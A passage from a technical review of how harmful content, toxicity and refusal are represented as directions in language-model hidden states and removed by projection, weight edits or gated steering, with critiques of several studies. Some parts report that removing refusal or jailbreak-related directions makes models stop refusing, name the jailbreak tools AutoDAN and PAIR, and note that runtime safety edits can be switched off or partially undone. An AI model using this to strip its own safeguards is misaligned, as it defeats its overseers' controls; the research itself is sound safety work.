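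PCA picks δ only if the total variance along it exceeds the variance along every other direction, such as topic. When 10% of the examples are harmful, the factor λ(1 − λ) is 0.09, so the variance along topic can easily be larger. The factor peaks at 0.25 when half are harmful, but then the score can't separate the classes, because their averages lie equally far from the centre and squaring removes the sign that tells them apart. If more than half are harmful and both classes have the same spread, harmless examples score higher on average. An unusual harmless example can also get a high score at any λ.

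The tests stayed in the favourable range, using 3,000 question-and-answer examples of which 10% to 30% were harmful. These are the detection results for Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) when 30% of the examples were harmful. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

| k | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 54.0% | 58.9% |
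| 2 | 0.671 | 47.1% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 0.666 | 43.3% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 0.599 | 36.9% | 73.8% |
| 16 | 0.579 | 34.9% | 79.2% |
| 32 | 0.593 | 37.9% | 62.4% |

Even the best setting is a weak detector. Its precision and recall imply that it discards 530 of the 900 harmful examples along with 452 harmless ones. At k = 16, the filter discards about two thirds of the dataset, and 35% of what it discards is harmful, compared with 30% of the full dataset.

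Choi and colleagues take the decline as a sign that a small subspace captures harm. More cautiously, the later components may mostly represent topic and style, which add noise to the score. Harm could still have further directions that PCA ranks low because the data varies little along them.

The filter was more useful than you would expect from its AUROC. A model fine-tuned on all the data gave harmful answers 40.9% of the time. Filtering the data reduced this to 29.6%, while discarding the same number of examples at random reduced it only to 37.5%. Filtering by the true labels gave 32.0%, slightly worse than the imperfect filter. Choi and colleagues suggest that some examples labelled harmless also damage safety, and that their filter catches some of them.

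### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Its weight vector w is a direction, and the probability that it assigns to "harmful" is σ(w·x + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can train a separate probe for each kind of harm, stack the weight vectors and apply SVD. This needs labels for each category, with harmless examples for comparison. (SVD also works on gradients, as a method in the next section shows.)

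Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did this for 55 categories, including employment scams, data theft and racial hate. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and trained the probes on the attention output at each layer, for all tokens. Each probe used ten harmful prompts from its category and ten harmless prompts, the same for every probe, from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on held-out data averaged 0.90.

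They measured the size of the resulting subspace by its effective rank K, the smallest number m of singular values that satisfies

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ = 0.95, K was 1 at every layer but one, so at those layers a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

This result is more informative about the probes than about harm. If 55 vectors of equal length all have the same cosine c with one another, the first component's share is (1 + 54c)/55. A share of 95% therefore requires a cosine of about 0.95, so the probes for scams, hate and weapons were almost the same vector. Zhao and colleagues computed mean differences by category from the same collection of harmful questions, using Qwen2-7B. Their harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. If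 55 directions all had pairwise cosines of 0.6, the first component would account for 61%, and reaching 95% would take 49 components.

The shared Alpaca prompts are a likely reason for the near-identical probes. All 55 probes separated harmful questions from the same ten harmless instructions, so anything peculiar to those ten could enter every weight vector. Several other results fit this explanation:

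- When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on other collections of harmful requests and school mathematics problems, mean accuracy was 0.65.
- The highest-scoring words for the weapons probe at layer 16 began with "Talal", "the" and "Halifax". The same three words were among the top four for data theft at layer 19.
- They also sorted the weight vectors into clusters and compared these with the known groupings of the categories. The agreement was no better than chance.

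Matched harmless prompts for each category would have been a much better test of whether the 55 harms share a direction.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, which they interpret as evidence of further structure within each category. They may be right, but probe weights, like those in the LDA example above, are chosen for classification and can miss part of the mean difference. The second probe could then be using what remains of that same difference.

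They then intervened at five layers, either removing directions or steering along the dominant one, and collected answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe, and measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
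| Nothing | 89% | 55% |
| Whole subspace | 91% | 51% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% |

Two extra safe answers in 100 could easily be chance. There is also no obvious reason why removing a harm direction would improve general knowledge by five points, so MMLU differences of this size may be noise too. Shah and colleagues see the similar results of the two removals as support for a rank of one, but two interventions that both have almost no effect would give similar results whatever the rank.

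Steering had a much larger effect. The formula was

x′ = ‖x‖(x − αv) / ‖x − αv‖

which pushes the vector a fixed distance against v and restores its length. At the best strength all 100 answers were safe, and Shah and colleagues report a minor loss on MMLU. Since the unsteered model already answered 89 safely, the gain comes from 11 requests. A stronger test used AutoDAN, a program that optimises harmful prompts to get past refusal. Steering reduced its success rate from 94% to 50% on Llama but left it at 100% on Qwen2-7B. The choice of vectors mattered too. When the directions came from the full hidden states instead of the attention output, steering brought no consistent improvement, and removing the whole subspace did best, with 94% safe answers.

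Removing a component sets it to zero, while steering can push it far below zero, to values that may be rare in ordinary text. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the original component caused the harmful output.

### Choosing the number of directions

The singular values are the usual starting point for choosing the number of directions, k. A steep drop after the k-th value suggests keeping k directions. Wang and colleagues' Wikipedia data shows such a drop after the first component. A drop also makes the estimated subspace more reliable, because if the k-th and (k + 1)-th values are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can swap the two directions and change the subspace. A useful control is a set of pairs in which both texts are harmless and one paraphrases the other. Singular values no larger than those from the control could come from rewording alone.

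The explained-variance rule uses the same values to keep the fewest components that account for a share τ of the variance. The number kept depends on τ, and the choice of τ is arbitrary. In Shah and colleagues' second set of probes, no layer had an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95, but every layer did when τ was lowered to 0.84. The number also depends on the model. Text encoders in image generators have shown much higher ranks, which matter for the limits of a fixed subspace.

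A direction's share of variance measures how much the data vary along it, but its effect on the output depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. A high share is therefore not evidence of causal importance. If the output depends on 0·h₁ + 10·h₂, and h₁ has variance 99 while h₂ has variance 1, the first direction explains 99% of the variance but has no effect on the output. The average embedding in GPT-2 is a milder, real example. It dominated the uncentred decomposition but mostly encoded commas and common words.

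Held-out detection means choosing the number of directions, k, that best separates labelled examples not used to find those directions. Choi and colleagues chose k between 1 and 4 this way, but 100 labelled examples are too few to distinguish AUROCs as close as 0.687 and 0.671. The held-out examples should also come from different sources than the training data, because otherwise the chosen k may include directions that capture style rather than harm.

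Testing stability under resampling requires estimating the subspace several times from different samples. For two estimates with bases V₁ and V₂, a convenient measure of overlap is the sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for random ones. Comparing whole subspaces is better than comparing single vectors, because two directions with nearly equal singular values may rotate from sample to sample while the plane they span stays the same.

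Mohammad and Bayazıt found cosines above 0.97 between LDA directions from five random splits of their data. Each split used 80% of the examples for training, so any two training sets shared most of their examples, and agreement should be high. As with the estimates from 50 and 500 pairs, an error shared by all the samples would not make the directions differ.

These four criteria can rule out directions that are mostly noise. Finding out which of the remaining directions affect the output requires removing them one at a time.

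### Judging harm and refusing

A direction can be stable and causally important and still represent something other than harm. Safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so comparing the two groups mixes the request's harmfulness with the model's tendency to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues faced this problem too, since they estimated both of their directions from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. As described earlier, they therefore measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the whole input. They checked this approach on cases where the model had erred. At the end of the request, harmful requests that it had accepted mostly lay closer to the harmful group, and harmless ones that it had refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of the whole input, the accepted requests lay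 closer to the harmless group and the refused ones closer to the harmful group, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers.

In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. For comparison, hidden states of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14. The steering experiment described earlier is more direct evidence.

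Harmfulness and refusal are still connected. Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' representation of harmfulness contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to cause it.

Fine-tuning can further separate harmfulness from refusal. After training on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, a model accepted new harmful requests, but its hidden states at the end of those requests still grouped with those of harmful requests. A detector based on these hidden states can therefore keep working after this kind of training. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of the jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It did far worse than Llama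 Guard 3 on jailbreaks built on prompt templates, catching 53.5% against 91.4%. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and leave open how larger models encode harmfulness and refusal.

### Several components in safety behaviour

Refusal itself may involve more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts and studied how its hidden states changed. At each layer, they fitted the linear map Wx + b that best predicts the hidden state after training from the state x before it. They applied SVD to W − I, which is zero if training only added the same vector b to every state. This method needs both versions of the model but no contrast pairs. Because it looks only at what training changed, it can miss whatever the original model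 already represented, perhaps including its recognition of toxic content.

With ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, the effective rank kept rising to the last layer. The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it at layer 25 left the model unable to refuse.

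The smaller components responded to features of jailbreak prompts, such as a fictional setting or a mention of ChatGPT. The sixth component at layer 14 responded to a pattern typical of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Removing it made the model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but the model still refused other types. An explained-variance rule might well have discarded this component despite its effect on PAIR prompts. The component represents a style of prompt more than harm itself, and Pan and colleagues warn that models may be learning spurious correlations like this from safety training.

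They also argue that an ordinary probe for refusal is a blend of several such directions. In early layers, the best of the first 100 components predicted refusal about as well as the probe did, although every component had a cosine near zero with the probe. This evidence is ambiguous, because a hundred perpendicular components with cosines of 0.1 each would account for the entire probe (100 × 0.1² = 1), whereas cosines of 0.01 would account for only 1% of its squared length. The sum of the squared cosines would distinguish the two cases.

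The features that a method combines into one harm direction can determine whether intervening on that direction makes a model safer or less safe. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed their harm direction at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on jailbreak prompts that it normally refuses. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that steering against the harmfulness direction led models to judge harmful requests harmless. But Shah and colleagues got safer answers from Llama-3.1-8B by steering against their own harm direction.

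The studies may conflict because they used different vectors and tokens, or because of the sign of the direction. SVD can return v or −v, and Shah and colleagues don't describe how they determined which way their dominant direction pointed. If it pointed away from harm, subtracting it would have pushed the model towards treating requests as harmful, so we would expect more refusals. MMLU would barely reveal this change, because its questions rarely resemble requests a model might refuse.

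A better-controlled estimate would use four groups of requests: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. With the groups weighted equally, the harmful average minus the harmless average gives a harmfulness direction, and the refused average minus the accepted average gives a refusal direction. Harmful requests that are accepted and harmless requests that are refused are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues found that their models refused almost everything in two standard collections of harmful requests, so they had to take accepted examples from a third, whose requests may also differ in style.

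## Removing harmful directions inside a language model

Researchers use harm subspaces to change a language model's output by shifting its hidden states, by shrinking the part of them that lies in the subspace, or by editing the weights so that some layers can no longer add to that part. Most of the tests described here concern toxic language, in models released between 2019 and 2025. Several methods have cut average toxicity scores by a third to a half, but they usually make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

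### Three operations

The simplest operation subtracts the same vector from every hidden state:

h′ = h − αv

Here v is a harm direction of length one, and α sets the strength of the steering. The study of 55 kinds of harm used this method, then restored the steered vector to its original length.

Projection removal subtracts an amount that depends on the hidden state:

h′ = h − βPh

With β = 1 the whole component in the subspace disappears, and with β = 0.5 half of it stays. (Partial removal also solves a certain penalised problem, which a later section derives.)

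A weight edit changes the matrix W that produces a layer's output:

W′ = (I − P)W

After the edit, the layer's output never has a component in the harm subspace. But a transformer layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the edit doesn't remove any harmful component that another part of the model has already added.

The operations differ in how they treat a vector with no harmful component. For example, the hidden state (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the earlier direction v = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2v gives (−0.4, −2.2), so the component along v goes from 0 to −2, a value that may be unusual for the model. Projection removal and a weight edit both leave the hidden state unchanged, but the weight edit also stops the edited layer from adding a harmful component to it. If the layer would have added (1, 0), it now adds (0.64, −0.48), and the component along v stays at 0.

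The hidden state (2, 1) starts with a component of 2 along v. Full projection removal sets this component to 0. The weight edit leaves it at 2 and only prevents the layer from adding another 0.6.

Projection removal therefore looks safest for harmless text, though it still changes most such text, which rarely has a component of exactly zero along the harmful directions. In Wang and colleagues' study, the masked comments also had components along the toxic directions, and removal took those out.

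### Editing the weights layer by layer

ProFS, the method of Uppaal and colleagues, edits the feed-forward networks in a model's middle and upper layers. Each of these networks has two matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a list of coefficients m₁, m₂, …, and the second stores one vector for each coefficient, which researchers call a value vector. The output is the weighted sum

m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

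where wᵢ is the i-th value vector. Multiplying the second matrix by I − P removes the toxic part of every value vector. The edit doesn't cover attention, which can go on writing into the toxic subspace.

ProFS finds a separate subspace for each layer it edits. In GPT-2 medium (2019), which has 24 layers, it removes two directions from every layer starting at layer 11. In the larger models it removes ten directions per layer, starting at layer 11 in GPT-J 6B (2021) and at layer 15 in OPT 6.7B (2022) and Mistral 7B (2023). Uppaal and colleagues start at these later layers because editing them reduced toxicity while raising perplexity less.

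To measure toxicity, they had the model continue prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The results for GPT-2 medium, with toxicity out of 100, were:

| Version | Training pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.36 | 29.86 |
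| ProFS | 500 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| ProFS without the step that protects the average embedding | 500 | 9.91 | 94.89 |

ProFS cut toxicity by 44%, against 24% for DPO, with a quarter of the data. But it also raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO hardly changed it, so one could reasonably prefer either. A toxicity score can be misleading on its own. The version in the last row had by far the best score, but its continuations were nonsense.

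Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow test of usefulness, so for the larger models Uppaal and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. The average fell from 64.2% to 63.6% in Mistral 7B and rose from 51.9% to 52.5% in GPT-J, changes small enough to ignore.

In GPT-2, ProFS lowered toxicity somewhat with five pairs and substantially with 50. Even with the labels of half the pairs swapped, its results barely changed, whereas DPO's got worse. This is because SVD ignores the order of the texts in a pair, and the direction's sign doesn't affect the removal step, since projecting a vector away from v is the same operation as projecting it away from −v. DPO learns from a swapped pair to prefer the toxic text.

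The procedure isn't specific to toxicity, and Uppaal and colleagues also applied it to 500 examples of preferred and rejected answers from a general dialogue dataset, in which GPT-4 had written the preferred ones. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, chose the edited Mistral 7B's answers over the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. This shows that the edit can improve answers in general, but the GPT-4 answers probably differed from the others in style as well as in helpfulness and harmlessness, and the edit may have picked up any of these differences.

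To explain why a projection should do roughly what preference training does, Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of one DPO step. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, they show that the first DPO step changes the weights by an average over pairs, where each term combines the toxic and non-toxic embeddings with the output vectors of the tokens that follow them. This average contains the toxic directions, but also the common-word direction and noise, which shrinks only as the number of pairs grows. ProFS uses SVD to pick out the shared directions directly. In GPT-2, the toxic subspace captured more of the actual first-step gradient than of a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more pairs. This comparison covers only the first of DPO's many training steps.

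### One subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base by removing only some value vectors, which assumes that the rest are not toxic. They trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments, ranked the value vectors by their cosine with the probe's weight vector, and set the coefficients of the top 500 to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

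Ranking value vectors by toxicity can miss some that contribute to toxic text, partly because coefficients can be negative. One value vector at layer 22 of Qwen3 has "heed" and "stable" among its highest-scoring tokens, but the highest-scoring tokens for its negative are almost all swear words. The ranking counts this vector as non-toxic, even though the model can produce swear words when the vector's coefficient is negative. Several mostly harmless vectors can also add up to a toxic one. If the second coordinate stands for toxicity, (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3) are both mostly about something else, but their sum is (0, 0.6), which has only a toxic component.

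Another possible explanation is that many other value vectors each contain a little toxicity. GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 value vectors (24 layers with 4,096 each), and the experiment deleted about half of one percent of them. Under either explanation, removing the toxic directions from all the value vectors makes more sense than deleting a few whole vectors.

ProFS does this, but Duan and colleagues doubt that it finds the right directions at every layer. The top directions in some layers of Qwen3 had no visible connection to toxicity, and GPT-2 medium had the same problem near its output. At layer 22 the top tokens were single letters, and at layer 23 they included "and", "the" and "in". ProFS edits layers this high, so if it found the same directions there, it would remove something that ordinary sentences need. ProFS guards against this with the projection that protects the average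 embedding, but Duan and colleagues may not have reproduced that step exactly.

Their own method, GLOSS, uses the single network-wide subspace described earlier, built from candidate directions that pass a bad-word filter. To pass, a candidate must score one or two standard deviations above the average, depending on the model. PCA on the remaining candidates then keeps enough components to explain 75% to 80% of their variance, which gave 5 to 14 directions in the six models tested. GLOSS removes these directions from the same feed-forward matrix that ProFS edits, for example in layers 15 to 32 of Llama-3.1-8B.

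As discussed earlier, centring the surviving directions for PCA could remove what they share. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the first direction decodes to profanity or sexual terms in every model. Some decoded tokens aren't offensive, such as "male" and "female" for the second direction in Llama-3.1-8B and "albums" for the first direction in GPT-J.

Duan and colleagues compared GLOSS with ProFS and DPO, running all three themselves. In the table, each cell gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and then perplexity:

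| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (2025) | 0.471 / 11.85 | 0.368 / 12.85 | 0.277 / 14.67 | 0.262 / 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (2025) | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.392 / 11.28 | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.253 / 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base (2025) | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.292 / 9.92 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.214 / 10.14 |
| GPT-J 6B (2021) | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.367 / 13.96 | 0.374 / 14.53 | 0.283 / 14.27 |
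| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.275 / 10.71 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.245 / 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.291 / 15.16 | 0.231 / 18.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 |

GLOSS beats ProFS on both measures in all six models. The difference in toxicity is large in Qwen3-8B and GPT-J and tiny in Gemma 2. DPO again has the lowest perplexity of the three methods in every model.

A much simpler method was nearly as good as GLOSS. The model checks its own output, tries again if the text looks harmful, and refuses if repeated attempts fail. The method gave toxicity scores between 0.242 and 0.304 and left perplexity practically unchanged. It did slightly better than GLOSS on Qwen3-8B, where GLOSS scored 0.243, and slightly worse on the other five models. It needs extra computation for every answer, and some answers are refusals.

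Two control experiments help show what the subspace contributes. Skipping the bad-word filter on Qwen3-8B raised toxicity from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24, so the filter helps. Removing the same number of random directions, perpendicular to the ones GLOSS removes, left toxicity at 0.462, about its original level, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. Oddly, the random removal raised perplexity to 13.83, more than GLOSS did. Eight random directions out of 4,096 should contain about 0.2% of a typical vector's squared length, so it is hard to see why removing them would do so much damage.

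GLOSS also needed more data than the ProFS results on GPT-2 suggest. With 50 pairs, toxicity in Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.452 to 0.428, while perplexity rose to 13.20. Most of the benefit came between 100 and 500 pairs, and increasing the number to 2,000 added almost nothing.

These toxicity scores cover only the first ten tokens of each continuation, and a low score doesn't guarantee good text. In one published example, the edited Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm not interested in your business" several times in a row and scored 0.012.

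Duan and colleagues report that toxicity also stayed low under two automated jailbreak methods. They ran this test only on base models, which have no safety training to get around, and they measured how toxic the wording was. We can't tell from these results whether the edit would stop a model from giving dangerous help in polite language.

### Directions from gradients

ProFS and GLOSS find their directions by comparing toxic and harmless texts. Such a comparison can turn up directions that accompany toxicity without influencing the output. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, instead look for directions along which a change in the hidden state would change the probability of a toxic word. Their procedure is:

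1. Take 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity above 0.5, and have the model continue each one for up to 20 tokens.
2. Score each continuation with a toxicity classifier, then remove one token at a time and score it again. A token counts as toxic if removing it lowers the score by at least 0.5.
3. For every toxic token y, compute the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the final-layer hidden state h that produced it, and scale the gradient to length one.
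4. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix, apply SVD and keep the top k directions.
5. While the model generates text, replace h with h − βPh at the final layer before it computes each next token.

Working out the gradient shows what kind of directions this finds. Suppose that token j has the output vector u_j and the score u_j·h, as in the formula for next-token probabilities given earlier. Then

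∇ log p(y) = u_y − Σⱼ pⱼu_j

This is the toxic token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities pⱼ. The context affects the result only through these probabilities. Singh and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating toxicity as a property of single words, and they use whole continuations to decide which tokens count as toxic. But their directions come largely from those tokens' output vectors, so they still represent single words. The method also uses no harmless text for comparison. The weighted average comes mostly from the vectors of ordinary words, and nothing keeps it out of the subspace.

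Singh and colleagues set k, the number of dimensions in the harm subspace, to 1,024 for every model, following an earlier method. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the subspace takes up a quarter of them. GLOSS used only five directions for the same model. A random vector has, on average, a quarter of its squared length inside a subspace of this size. Singh and colleagues prove that their intervention leaves a hidden state unchanged if it is perpendicular to the subspace. The proof is correct, but hardly any real hidden state will meet that condition with a subspace this large.

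They chose β separately for each model. In Mistral 7B, toxicity fell steadily as β grew. Perplexity stayed near its original level at first but rose sharply once β reached about 0.7, so they used 0.5. Removal worked best at the final layer and had little effect in the early and middle layers.

| Model | β | Toxicity | Perplexity | ProFS, toxicity | ProFS, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.5 | 50.39 → 31.39 | 7.71 → 9.19 | 34.78 | 8.94 |
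| Mistral 7B SFT (2023) | 0.6 | 39.29 → 25.94 | 8.96 → 12.18 | 28.73 | 10.52 |
| GPT-J 6B (2021) | 0.3 | 50.89 → 36.21 | 13.35 → 15.31 | 42.33 | 16.01 |
| GPT-2 medium (2019) | 0.1 | 54.25 → 53.93 | 30.01 → 30.16 | 24.49 | 33.46 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the method reduces toxicity without raising perplexity, but in their own results perplexity rose by 19%, 36% and 15% in the three larger models. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks changed by no more than half a percentage point. In GPT-J, the method achieved lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS. In the two Mistral models, it achieved lower toxicity than ProFS but had higher perplexity. Using both methods together on Mistral 7B lowered toxicity further, to 29.68, with a perplexity of 9.23.

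The method did almost nothing in GPT-2 medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but ProFS more than halved toxicity in the same model. The setting of k offers a better explanation. Hidden states in GPT-2 medium have exactly 1,024 entries, so a subspace with 1,024 directions is the entire space. P is then the identity matrix, and with β = 0.1 the intervention becomes

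h′ = h − 0.1h = 0.9h

This shrinks every token's score by 10%, which slightly evens out the probabilities but leaves their order unchanged. It removes nothing specific to toxicity. If k really was 1,024 for this model, we would expect a negligible effect, and the experiment provides no evidence about small models.

Singh and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier on final-layer hidden states to predict whether the next token would be toxic, and removed the projection only when the classifier predicted toxicity. On Mistral 7B, toxicity was 28.60 and perplexity 8.58 with this gate, compared with 31.39 and 9.19 without it. Perplexity was still above the original model's 7.71, so the projection must have been removed fairly often on plain Wikipedia text. The gated version also used a slightly larger β, which probably helped lower toxicity.

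### Steering only where it is needed

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, developed gating into a general add-on for steering methods, called DSAS. Let T(h) be the hidden state after any intervention, and let g(h) be a number between 0 and 1. The gated version is

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

Subtracting a fixed vector with the gate gives h − g(h)αv. A harmless token with g = 0.05 then moves only a twentieth of the full distance. The gate helps most with this kind of edit, because without it a fixed vector shifts harmless and harmful text by the same amount.

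The gate is a probe of the kind described earlier, with separate weights for each layer. In the toxicity experiments, it was trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic controls. With so few examples and so many dimensions, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by chance, so the method first uses PCA to reduce the data to five dimensions. Training uses the average hidden state of each sentence because the individual tokens have no toxicity labels. During generation, the method applies the gate to each token, so it can steer part of a sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

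If the two groups are hard to tell apart at some layer, the classifier's output stays near 0.5, so DSAS steers every token at about half the usual strength, like a weaker version of ordinary steering.

Comparing steering methods fairly is difficult, since each can trade more toxicity for less damage by changing its strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength and plotted the whole trade-off, in which the gated versions generally did better. They also picked one comparable setting for each method, the one with the lowest toxicity that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on MMLU by at most 3% relative to the original model. At that setting, toxicity in percent was:

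| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (2024) | Gemma 2 2B (2024) | Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Fixed vector | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |

LinEAS learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of the hidden states. CAST is an older conditional method that makes one yes-or-no decision about each input. In all three models, DSAS improved both methods it was added to, though part of the improvement may come from the control sentences, which weren't used with the ungated methods. CAST also beat LinEAS with DSAS on the largest model, so gating each token isn't always better than making one decision per input.

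Using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, the researchers steered a model away from the topic and towards refusals, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale. The continuation turned into a passage about computer programming with an ungated fixed vector, but remained a story about an old man and his children with DSAS, even at twice the steering strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided the word but drifted into incoherent text about files and numbers, because the gate doesn't improve the effect of the underlying intervention on related prompts.

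Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and the intervention together. They found that the gates learned to stay open for nearly everything, because the objective didn't reward them for closing. They fixed this by adding a penalty for any change to the hidden states of the control sentences. Joint training reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B to as low as 0.91%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was not clearly better than training the gate separately.

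DSAS also worked on an image generator, where the goal was to blur pictures only if the prompt mentioned a chosen object. It mostly left other pictures unchanged, but it usually blurred the whole image instead of just the object.

A gate can only narrow where an intervention applies. It is itself a linear classifier, so harmful content that it fails to detect gets little or no steering. In those cases, the model would have been safer if the intervention had been applied without the gate.

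### Cost, reversibility and side effects

| Method | What it needs in advance | Extra cost per token | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | 500 pairs | none | restore the old weights |
| GLOSS | 500 pairs and a word list | none | restore the old weights |
| Final-layer removal | 2,000 prompts and a toxicity classifier | about 3% more time on Mistral 7B | switch it off |
| DSAS | 32 control sentences on top of the steering data | about 2d operations per steered layer | switch it off |

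None of these steps takes much computation. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the DSAS gate takes about 8,000 operations at each layer, while multiplying by a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes over 30 million.

Editing weights and intervening during generation can often have the same effect. Since ((I − P)W)x = (I − P)(Wx), projecting the layer's output every time has the same effect as ProFS, leaving aside any constant that the layer adds. Conversely, Singh and colleagues point out that removal at the final layer is equivalent to changing the output matrix, so it could be built into the weights once to save the 3%. Subtracting a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a constant in the layer. Only a gate has to run during generation, because its value depends on the text.

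Who controls the model matters, because anyone who runs it can switch off a runtime intervention, while someone who has only the edited weights can't directly recover what a full projection removed. If an edit removes only a fraction β of the component in the subspace, multiplying what remains by 1/(1 − β) restores it exactly. With β = 0.5, the harmful information is still there at half its size. This makes little difference at the final layer, where only the output step follows, but in the middle of the network, later layers could in principle amplify the information again.

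Side effects are harder to compare across the studies because their figures aren't on the same scale. For the unmodified GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues report a toxicity of 48.00 and Singh and colleagues report 54.25, although both used Detoxify and the same prompts. The length of the continuations may explain some of the difference. Singh and colleagues scored 20 tokens and Duan and colleagues scored 10, and both cite Uppaal and colleagues for the procedure. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used other prompts and another classifier, so their 3.98% can't be compared with any number in the first three studies.

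Duan et al. and Singh et al. both tested ProFS on GPT-J, which allows a rough comparison of their results. ProFS lowered toxicity by 17% in each study, which suggests that relative changes are more comparable between the studies than raw scores. In relative terms, GLOSS did better than final-layer removal, lowering toxicity by 38% compared with 29% and raising perplexity by 8% compared with 15%. However, this comparison covers only one model, from 2021, and nobody has yet compared the two methods under the same conditions.

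## Removing harmful directions from the prompts of image generators

Projection removal also works on image generators, where it usually changes the prompt's embedding before the model generates the image. The best-known method, SAFREE, builds its harm subspace from a short list of unsafe phrases, so it needs no contrast pairs. Later systems choose the directions to remove or the tokens to change differently, partly because putting every kind of harm on one list can weaken the protection.

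### How a prompt guides the picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, often 50 or 100, until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding per token. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding p and once with that of an empty prompt, ∅, and combines the two predictions:

noise = (1 + ω)·ε(z, p) − ω·ε(z, ∅)

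Here z is the unfinished picture in compressed form, and ω sets how strongly the prompt counts. The words affect the picture only through p, so a single change to p carries through every step and leaves the model's weights alone. As Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, point out, this also covers machine-optimised prompts that people can't read, since they pass through the same encoder. (Retraining the encoder is another option, which the next section covers.)

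### SAFREE step by step

SAFREE works as follows:

1. Embed K phrases that describe the unwanted content, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity, and make them the columns of a matrix C.
2. Form the projector onto their span, P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.
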